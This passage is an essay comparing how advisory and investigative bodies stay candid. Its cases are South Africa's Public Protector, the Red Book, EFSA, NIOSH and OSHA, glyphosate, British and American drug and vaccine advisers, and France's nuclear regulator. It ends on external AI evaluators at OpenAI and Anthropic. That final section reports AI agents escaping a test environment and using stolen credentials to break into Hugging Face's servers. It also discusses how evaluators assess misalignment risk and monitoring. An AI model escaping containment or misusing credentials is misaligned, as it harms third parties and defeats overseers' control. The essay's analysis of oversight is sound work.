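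Madonsela's term ended in October 2016, and Busisiwe Mkhwebane took over. Five well-known reports show what happened in court.

| Report | Public Protector | Remedy | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nkandla, 2014 | Madonsela | President to repay part of the cost | Upheld, 2016 |
| *State of Capture*, 2016 | Madonsela | President to appoint a judicial inquiry into corruption | Upheld, 2017 |
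| Reserve Bank and Absa, 2017 | Mkhwebane | Absa, a commercial bank, to repay public money; Parliament to start changing the Reserve Bank's constitutional mandate | Set aside, 2017 and 2018 |
| Vrede dairy project, 2018 | Mkhwebane | Provincial premier to discipline officials | Set aside, 2019 |
| President Ramaphosa's campaign donations, 2019 | Mkhwebane | Action over his alleged misleading of Parliament | Set aside, 2020; confirmed on appeal, 2021 |

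The 2016 ruling probably explains much of the rise in litigation. Officials could previously ignore a remedy they disliked, but after the ruling they had to comply or go to court. Zuma challenged Madonsela's last report too, so the lawsuits did not start with her successor.

The reversals seem to be more Mkhwebane's doing. Madonsela's remedies survived and Mkhwebane's did not, even though the same law already applied to both women by the time of Zuma's two main defeats. Judges found that Mkhwebane had misunderstood the law and her own powers. In the Reserve Bank case, the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she pay part of the legal costs herself, partly because she had not been honest about her investigation. Parliament removed her from office in September 2023.

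Mkhwebane's reports do not show that binding power makes an investigator cautious. Her demand that Parliament start changing the constitution was bolder than anything Madonsela had ordered. Her Vrede report, however, was too cautious. The project was meant to help poor farmers, and much of its money went elsewhere, but she did not properly investigate the politicians involved, and the court set the report aside for that reason. The ruling on binding power did not turn suggestions into commands either, because Madonsela had already written the Nkandla remedy as an instruction, giving Zuma 14 days to report to the National Assembly. These impressions come from a few famous reports, and a fair test of tone would need to include ordinary ones.

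The office-holder changed less than seven months after the ruling, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate the effect of the ruling from that of the new office-holder. Comparing Mkhwebane with her successor, Kholeka Gcaleka, would help, because both held the binding power. If courts set aside far fewer of Gcaleka's reports, the office-holder mattered more than the binding power.

Gcaleka's best-known report raises the question that Americans ask about acting inspectors general. In June 2023, while she was acting Public Protector, she cleared President Cyril Ramaphosa of wrongdoing in his handling of a theft of foreign currency from his farm. A few months later the National Assembly, where his party held most of the seats, chose her for the permanent post. Her report looked mild beside the 2022 finding of a panel led by a former chief justice that the president might have a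 case to answer, but the panel had to decide only whether there was enough evidence to justify a further inquiry. The Reserve Bank, which investigated separately, also cleared him of breaking its rules on foreign currency.

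## Scientific advisers who do not decide

Scientific advisers mostly use experiments and statistics to estimate what could go wrong, so they depend much less on nervous witnesses than accident investigators and ombudsmen, who examine past events. The advisers' record is therefore little help in judging witness candour, but it is useful for judging how candid reports are and whether the advice in them is followed.

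### The Red Book

By the late 1970s many American companies believed that regulators distorted the science to justify the rules they wanted. Agencies had fought over saccharin, nitrites in food and formaldehyde, and Congress asked for a study of whether someone other than the regulators should assess the risks. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Fourteen people wrote it, including a scientist from a car workers' union and another from a chemical company.

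They had two proposals to consider. A bill from Representative William Wampler would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists whose conclusions would have bound the agencies. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a part-time panel whose findings an agency would have to presume valid unless it could rebut them.

Supporters of these plans argued that an agency expecting to defend a rule in court would overstate a hazard it wanted to regulate and understate one it had decided to leave alone. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the adviser who does not decide is the one with a reason to exaggerate.

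The committee rejected both plans, mainly because risk assessment always includes some policy choices, which would move to the new body along with the science. Suppose 10 per cent of rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 units, and a million workers breathe in 1 unit. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 0.1 per cent of the workers, or 1,000 people, will develop cancer. If there is a safe threshold above 1 unit, none will. When the experiment cannot show which is right, the assessor has to choose how cautious to be, and the committee thought an agency answerable for the final rule should make that choice.

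The committee also thought that assessors and regulators needed to talk to each other. Assessors must know which options a regulator is considering before they can estimate what each would achieve, and regulators need to hear how weak some of the evidence is. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the committee's National Academies book, compares agencies that combined the two jobs with others that divided them, and finds no structure that reliably produced better assessments.

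The committee recommended a clear conceptual line between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, rather than a separate body. Under *Recommendations*, the next chapter of the National Academies report, an agency would write up its assessment before deciding whether to regulate, distinguish the scientific basis of its conclusions from the policy basis, and send the assessment to independent scientists for review. The review would not bind the agency, but the committee expected serious criticism to make any agency reconsider.

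Advisers' influence varied a good deal in the cases the committee examined. Seventeen panels reviewed 722 ingredients in non-prescription medicines for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers accepted nearly all their safety judgements. But few of those judgements threatened an important product, and the FDA could turn them into rules. When another panel advised against approving the sweetener aspartame, the FDA's commissioner overruled it. After a panel of government scientists concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in animals, the consumer safety regulator banned formaldehyde foam insulation, but OSHA and the EPA declined to act on the finding.

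The committee's case against separation was a judgement, and its chairman called the members' views "necessarily subjective". The members had little data, all of it American and most of it from the 1970s. They could show that separation had disadvantages, but not that it had no benefits.

### Europe separates the two jobs

Europe chose the opposite arrangement after the mad cow crisis. In March 1996 the British government announced that the disease had probably infected people. A European Parliament inquiry then criticised the European Commission for putting the beef market ahead of public health and for letting British representatives have too much influence over its veterinary advisory committee. This was a complaint about the candour of the committee's reports, since the advisers had been too close to a government with an interest in cattle sales.

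The EU's General Food Law of 2002 created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks and left the decisions to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (2018) calls this separation the law's "single biggest innovation". EFSA has no laboratories and does no original research, according to its *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*. Its experts review existing studies, many of which come from the companies seeking approval.

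That reliance on company studies has been a lasting weakness. The European Commission's *The REFIT evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018) credited EFSA with giving EU measures a sounder scientific basis, but found that people still doubted how open and independent its assessments were. The EU responded in 2019 with a law that requires companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission and EFSA to publish them. Even an assessor that is separate from the decision-maker may rely on the applicant for its evidence, much as the NTSB relies on manufacturers' experts.

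The Commission later consulted the public for an evaluation of EFSA's work from 2017 to 2024. Food Safety News' *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025) reported that 188 responses came in, 59 of them from industry, and that respondents rated the agency's expertise most highly on biological hazards and contaminants. These ratings measure EFSA's reputation among people who chose to reply, so they cannot show whether its opinions are franker than the Commission's own would have been.

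Companies made a different complaint. Seed World's *Stakeholders Urge EFSA Reform to Boost EU Agri-Food Competitiveness* (2025) describes an open letter in which seed producers and other food businesses objected to long timelines and EFSA's limited contact with specialists. The Red Book committee had predicted these problems, though applicants waiting for approval would probably complain about a combined agency too.

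The benefit of separating advice from decisions is easiest to see when EFSA changes its mind. In 2016 it found that the available data on titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, gave no reason for concern. In 2021 it said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it in food the next year. An agency that had also licensed the additive would have had to explain that decision too. But EFSA still had to depart from its own earlier opinion, so separation had not removed the problem entirely. British experts who examined the same question thought EFSA had gone further than the evidence justified.

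### NIOSH recommends and OSHA decides

The United States had already tried separating scientific advice from regulation in workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created NIOSH, which recommends exposure limits, and OSHA, which sets them. Congress put them in different departments. NIOSH was to recommend limits on health grounds alone, according to a study of the asbestos rule published by the National Academies, while OSHA had to protect workers as far as was feasible.

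Congress expected NIOSH's recommendations to lead to OSHA's rules, but few did. By May 1982 NIOSH had sent documents to OSHA on more than 90 substances and other hazards. In its first ten years or so, OSHA issued permanent health standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule. The Red Book committee partly blamed the separation of the two agencies, because NIOSH had chosen its topics with little input from OSHA. OSHA had also hired its own scientists after 1976 and begun repeating NIOSH's work.

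Silica is an example of how long a recommendation can wait to be adopted. Cutting stone, brick or concrete releases fine silica dust, which scars the lungs. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* cites a NIOSH estimate that 1.7 million American workers breathe it. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, about half of what OSHA allowed in most industries.

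In the late 1980s OSHA reviewed hundreds of its old limits together and left the silica limit much as it was. NIOSH's figure was in dispute at the time. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional association that recommends its own limits, found NIOSH's reasoning unpersuasive because a second team had tested the lungs of the workers in one of the main studies and found an improvement instead of a decline. Its objection is in the rulemaking record archived by NIOSH. In 1992 a court struck down all the revised limits.

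OSHA tried again, but the White House budget office held its draft for more than two years before releasing it in August 2013, according to *Rulemaking History and Timeline*. The final rule, issued in March 2016, set the limit at 50 micrograms, the same limit NIOSH had proposed 42 years earlier. OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 600 lives a year, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*. A federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge in December 2017. Truthout's *Forty-Two Years Later, OSHA OKs Rule Protecting Workers From Silica* (2016) attributes the delay to court rulings, procedure and resistance from companies.

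The wait was very different for other hazards. For each one, the table gives the year NIOSH first recommended a standard to OSHA, taken from the Red Book's list, and the year of OSHA's next permanent rule.

| Hazard | NIOSH recommended a standard | OSHA issued a rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | 1974 | 1974 | Under a year |
| Cotton dust | 1974 | 1978 | 4 years |
| Formaldehyde | 1976 | 1987 | 11 years |
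| Methylene chloride | 1976 | 1997 | 21 years |
| Hexavalent chromium | 1975 | 2006 | 31 years |
| Silica | 1974 | 2016 | 42 years |
| Beryllium | 1972 | 2017 | 45 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 1972 | 1989, struck down in 1992 | OSHA's 1971 limit still applies |

NIOSH had no enforcement power in any of these years, so the lack of it cannot explain why OSHA acted on some recommendations within months and left others for decades. OSHA issued both of its quick rules before it came under two new constraints. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out its benzene rule and required it to show a significant risk before regulating, and from 1981 the White House reviewed the costs of major rules. The evidence on vinyl chloride was also unusually clear, because a Kentucky factory had just reported a cluster of rare liver cancers among its workers.

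NIOSH did not have to pay for its recommendations or enforce them, so it could easily have asked for too much, but on silica it apparently did not. OSHA concluded in 2016 that workers would still face a significant risk at 50 micrograms, the limit NIOSH had recommended, and chose it because it was the lowest that industry could feasibly meet. By then the hygienists' association that had doubted NIOSH was recommending 25 micrograms. OSHA's limits for beryllium and methylene chloride were stricter than the ones NIOSH had proposed in the 1970s, but its limit for hexavalent chromium was five times as high.

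These comparisons favour NIOSH because OSHA was most likely to act where the evidence had become strong. If NIOSH exaggerated other hazards, OSHA may not have acted on them. The Red Book committee reported complaints that NIOSH's documents lacked critical analysis and that its staff disregarded reviewers' comments. Separation let NIOSH publish what it thought workers' health required, but its recommendation had no effect on OSHA's limit until OSHA had repeated the work.

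### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, is often cited as a case of advisers exaggerating a risk. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

The usual explanation is that IARC looks at hazard and regulators look at risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, and the risk depends on how much of it people are exposed to. Bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard but poses little risk. IARC does assess only hazard, so readers can't tell from its label whether residues on bread are dangerous.

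That explains less than people suppose, because EFSA's conclusion was about hazard as well. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies chemicals by hazard alone, also decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify calling glyphosate a carcinogen. The bodies mainly disagreed about evidence:

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | Only those that were publicly available | Also unpublished studies supplied by manufacturers |
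| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Evidence of cancer in people | Limited | Very limited |
| Evidence of cancer in animals | Sufficient, partly because tumours rose with dose | Not enough, partly because some tumours appeared only at very high doses |

IARC's rule on publication let anyone check its evidence but excluded relevant data. EFSA had more studies, but outsiders could not read many of them at the time. Any investigator who has to decide whether to rely on confidential evidence faces a similar choice.

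The disagreement between IARC and EFSA cannot be explained only by whether they have to make the final decision, because neither decides whether farmers may use glyphosate. The EPA, which does decide this for the United States, agreed with EFSA. But in 2022 an American appeals court found that the EPA had not adequately supported its conclusion on cancer and set that part of its decision aside, so being responsible for the outcome did not guarantee that the regulator reasoned carefully.

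IARC was further from the decision than EFSA, though, and that distance may have played some part. Its experts had no application to consider and did not have to ask what farmers would spray instead. But IARC's rules excluded those questions, so its experts would have ignored them however responsible they felt. A more serious criticism is that IARC's methods lean towards finding hazards. By 2015 it had assessed more than 900 agents and had classed only one as probably not carcinogenic. However, IARC picks agents that scientists already suspect, and it had left about half of them unclassified for lack of evidence.

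The evidence on people now leans towards the regulators, but not strongly enough to show that IARC exaggerated. A 2017 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most worried IARC. A 2019 analysis that pooled several studies found a higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. In 2025 a journal retracted a review from 2000 that regulators had often cited, because of concerns that Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, had secretly helped to write it.

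The label had large effects even so. A California law on toxic chemicals, passed by the state's voters, relies on IARC's classifications, and tens of thousands of Americans sued Monsanto. In 2020 its new owner, Bayer, agreed to pay up to about $10.9 billion, mostly to settle those claims. The EU, meanwhile, renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and 2023. IARC had no power over anyone, but the California law and the courts gave its findings consequences.

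### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before they change a drug's legal class. In 2008 the council advised the government to keep cannabis in the lowest class, but the government moved it up. In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt criticised the decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, dismissed him on 30 October, saying he could not be a government adviser and also campaign against its policy.

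Johnson had a point about roles, because an adviser who campaigns for a policy looks less neutral. But Nutt had mostly been explaining how he ranked the harms of drugs, which was the council's job. Five more members resigned within two weeks.

In March 2010 the government published principles for dealing with its scientific advisers. Ministers promised to respect advisers' academic freedom, not to prejudge their advice and to explain publicly any decision to depart from it. Advisers had to accept that ministers may weigh other considerations, and neither side was to undermine mutual trust. Some scientists feared that ministers could use this last clause against another adviser like David Nutt.

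The council has continued to give unwelcome advice. It recommended against banning khat, a mild stimulant leaf, in 2013, and against bringing nitrous oxide under the main drugs law in 2023. Ministers banned both, gave reasons and dismissed nobody. The principles may therefore have helped advisers to be candid without making ministers more likely to follow their advice. But the principles are not law, and in 2011 Parliament removed the legal requirement for the council to include experts from particular fields, such as medicine and chemistry. A minister who wants milder advice could appoint different people without dismissing anyone.

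### The American vaccine committee

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, used both methods. On 9 June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy, a longstanding critic of vaccines, said the committee had lost the public's trust because of conflicts of interest. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or the response to Covid.

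Later that month the new members voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative that earlier reviews had found safe. In December they voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to leave the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. The committee had recommended vaccinating all infants since 1991.

Replacing all the committee's members produced different advice within weeks. The comparison is clean in one respect, because the committee's legal role did not change. It shows that an adviser's independence is worth little if the recipient can choose a new adviser at will. It does not show that advisers soften their views when they fear dismissal, because the members who might have done so had already gone, and the new ones may well have believed what they recommended.

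Kennedy did not always wait for the new committee either. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, bringing its schedule closer to Denmark's. Techdirt, a strongly critical news site, found no sign that the committee had been involved. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, including the American Public Health Association, which gives its own account of the case in *APHA lawsuit against Trump administration vaccine schedule, reconstituted ACIP gains steam*. In March a federal judge blocked the schedule changes and the new appointments, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The administration appealed, and one appeal judge said he could not tell what authority the order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

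A health secretary had more reason to replace the members of ACIP than most other advisers, because Congress had attached consequences to the committee's votes through other laws, without giving it enforcement power. The votes decide which vaccines a federal programme buys for poorer children, and most private insurers must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends once the CDC adopts the recommendation.

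Recipients have looked elsewhere for advice. Paediatricians published their own vaccine schedule, and groups of states began issuing joint recommendations. A minister who replaces advisers can therefore lose much of the old advisers' influence, which came partly from doctors' trust.

### France moves its experts into the regulator

France divided nuclear safety the way Europe later divided food safety. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), founded in 2001, gave expert opinions, and the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made the decisions. In 2023 the government proposed merging them. Deputies rejected the plan that March, complaining that it was badly prepared, but Parliament approved a new version in April 2024, which became law in May. The merged authority, the ASNR, opened on 1 January 2025.

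The government was planning new reactors and wanted decisions sooner. It also argued that a single body would make better use of scarce specialists. According to ASNR (2026), the law's title gives its purpose as meeting the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. That is an awkward reason to reorganise a safety body, though an agency can decide faster without being less strict.

Opponents feared that the experts would lose their independence. CGT Équipement's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*, a trade union paper, argues that an expert who assesses a risk before a decision must not work under the person who decides, and calls this an internationally recognised principle. EFSA is built on this principle, but the Red Book committee had considered and declined to recommend it. The opponents had a better argument in IRSN's practice of publishing its own opinions, which let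 readers see when the regulator had departed from its experts' advice.

The 2024 law tries to keep that benefit by requiring the authority to publish the results of expert work and to distinguish the people responsible for it from those who prepare decisions. The Red Book committee wanted a similar conceptual distinction. Decrees discussed at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale transferred some of IRSN's staff and activities to the armed forces ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission, which runs nuclear sites itself.

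By its own account in ASNR (2026), the authority set rules for publishing expert opinions, appointed a scientific director and combined the two emergency centres in its first year. Its board declared in March 2026 that it was "fully operational". These merger milestones are not yet evidence of the quality of the authority's decisions.

A researcher could count how often IRSN's opinions and ASN's decisions differed before the merger, and on what subjects. The same count for the ASNR would show whether published disagreements have become rarer, but not why. If they have, the experts and decision-makers might be settling their differences earlier, as the Red Book committee would have hoped, or the experts might have stopped putting their objections in writing.

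## How candid AI evaluators can be now

Most people who test advanced AI models do so at the invitation of the company they assess, which decides what they see and often has a say in what they publish. By contrast, the companies that run France's reactors could never choose the country's nuclear experts, even after France moved those experts into the authority that uses their advice.

### Who tests models, and on what terms

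The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, still had no statutory powers in early 2026, so it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is in the same position. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models. The US government has not published its voluntary testing framework of August 2026, so outsiders cannot check what companies promised under it.

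The European Commission's AI Office is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, demand access to the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how companies behave towards an evaluator that can fine them.

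Private groups do much of the remaining evaluation work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. It also works with the UK institute and gives the EU's AI Office technical help. Apollo Research specialises in models that might secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave.

Until recently these groups mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release comes too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Apollo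 wanted evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees.

An accident made the companies more receptive. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. Its investigation is the closest the AI industry has come to an accident-board inquiry, although the company under investigation chose the investigator. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators.

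Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

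### What employees can tell an evaluator

An embedded evaluator can learn things from conversation that no test would reveal, such as which safety check the staff usually skip, but the employees who know these things have a lot to lose.

*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain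 what each person had done.

The three give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

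OpenAI has given too little detail for an outsider to choose between these accounts. A single explanation may not fit all three cases, because two involve contact with outsiders and Wang's, as she describes it, does not.

The uncertainty may matter as much as the truth to an employee deciding whether to talk to an evaluator. METR could not punish Korbak, but his employer could, and he lost his job after an inquiry in which speaking to METR was part of his work. If OpenAI is right, employees who follow the rules have little to fear. But Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues no longer know what is allowed, and they ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Their evidence that the dismissals have frightened people is their own impression. A count of the employees who agreed to speak to METR before and after October would be better evidence, if METR or OpenAI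 published one.

The terms for embedded evaluators also restrict their conversations with staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a list of approved staff approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

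The second obstacle is attestation, a formal statement by the company that something is true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's summary of the rule, under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

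There is a reasonable case for attestation, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and readers can hold a company to a formal statement more easily than to an informal remark. But a company asked for an attestation will know that somebody has talked.

Suppose an employee has the same stakes as the engineer on the imaginary ferry, and so will talk only if her chance of being punished is below 4 per cent. The evaluator keeps her name secret but asks the company to confirm what she said. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the company would want to punish the source, and that it would then guess at random among the approved employees who could have known. Her risk is 20 per cent divided by the number of those employees. That is 10 per cent if there are two and 2 per cent if there are ten, so she will talk only if there are more than five. These figures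 are invented, but they show why a short list of approved staff can discourage even the people on it from talking.

A conversation with an employee can be useful even if Apollo never quotes it. The employee can tell the evaluators which logs to read, and if Apollo has access to those logs, it may publish what it finds there.

Employees can also go to a regulator. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for tips in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Supporters of separation would expect few employees to use a channel run by a body that can fine their employer. Those who think protections matter more would say employees might trust it more than an evaluator whose sources their employer can guess. The number and quality of tips from AI company employees would be some of the best evidence on which view is right, but the Commission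 would have to publish that information.

### What evaluators may publish

Transluce began a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The table compares them with Apollo's and with those of METR's October 2026 assessment at Anthropic.

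| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | | Nothing from employees without attestation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
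| What the evaluator may say about the limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether its findings depended on it | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

In exchange for access, the AI evaluators have agreed to let companies edit their reports before publication, something like what the NTSB refused to let the FAA do in 1970. However, the companies may remove only certain kinds of information and cannot rewrite the conclusions. Transluce will also give an unredacted copy of its report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is similar to an inspector general reporting to Congress, except that the committee is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI.

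Anthropic says it keeps some evidence from the public because the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both are sincere concerns for a frontier AI company, but a company would also cite commercial sensitivity to hide something embarrassing, and readers cannot tell the difference.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an evaluator can publish under such terms. In August 2026 Anthropic released a report on the risks of its models, including the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but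 also wrote that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

So the public statement was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but gave readers less idea of how close the company was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out the difference, and Anthropic let METR do so.

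METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its high-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and to explain that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

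These redactions weaken one of the best defences of investigators without enforcement power, which is that sceptics can check their evidence. Readers of METR's assessment cannot examine the redacted evidence, so they must decide how far to trust METR. Those who suspect it of alarmism, or of friendship with Anthropic, therefore have a reason to discount the report.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. Other companies could then copy safety measures that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions. The November assessment suggests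 that these can be large when the subject is how a company does its research, because that is where competitors have the most to learn.

All of METR's recent reviews of Anthropic have criticised the company's reasoning but agreed with its conclusion. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and later experience showed that the model could not do the work. In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of the August report about models that might act against their developers' wishes. It judged the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but its best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly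 because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Based on non-public examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The pattern resembles the mine regulator's review of itself after Upper Big Branch, which was frank about the regulator's lapses but played down their consequences. But METR may be right. Anthropic's conclusion could be true even if its argument is weak, and METR gave reasons for agreeing that do not depend on that argument. The test will be whether an evaluator that believes the risk is high says so when it needs the company's permission for its next assessment.

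### Chinese and American models

The US centre's public record depends heavily on whose model it is testing. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to study Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That September the centre published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models tested. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The centre later published an evaluation of another Chinese company's model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

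The same month, OpenAI described how the centre, working with the company, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Most of the details became public through OpenAI. The DeepSeek report includes American models only as the standard that the Chinese models failed to meet.

National interest is one explanation, and the action plan makes it an official one. The centre is also part of the department that promotes American industry, much as the Ethiopian crash investigators worked under a ministry whose government owned the airline. But there are more ordinary explanations. Anybody can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre needed no permission and had no confidential information to protect. Publishing a flaw in a product that millions of people use, before the company has fixed it, would help criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic might also stop sharing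 unreleased models with the centre if it criticised them in press releases.

The centre used to be more even-handed. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on a version of Anthropic's Claude and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. The UK institute has sometimes hidden companies' names. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours, so readers learned that safeguards were generally weak, but no company had to answer for its own safeguards.

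### What findings have changed

Companies have acted quickly on problems they could fix with engineering. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had repaired the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one working day of the US centre's report. It also said that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The same month, Anthropic described similar work with both institutes and said that a weakness identified in that work had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

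METR's work has also preceded changes in practice. In October 2026 it reported that when its testers arrived, OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR also published a second version of its review of Anthropic's February report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report in line with METR's criticisms.

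On 10 November 2026, five days after METR judged that Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said observations of current models were not the reason. METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's staff had the same data and the company could have reached it alone.

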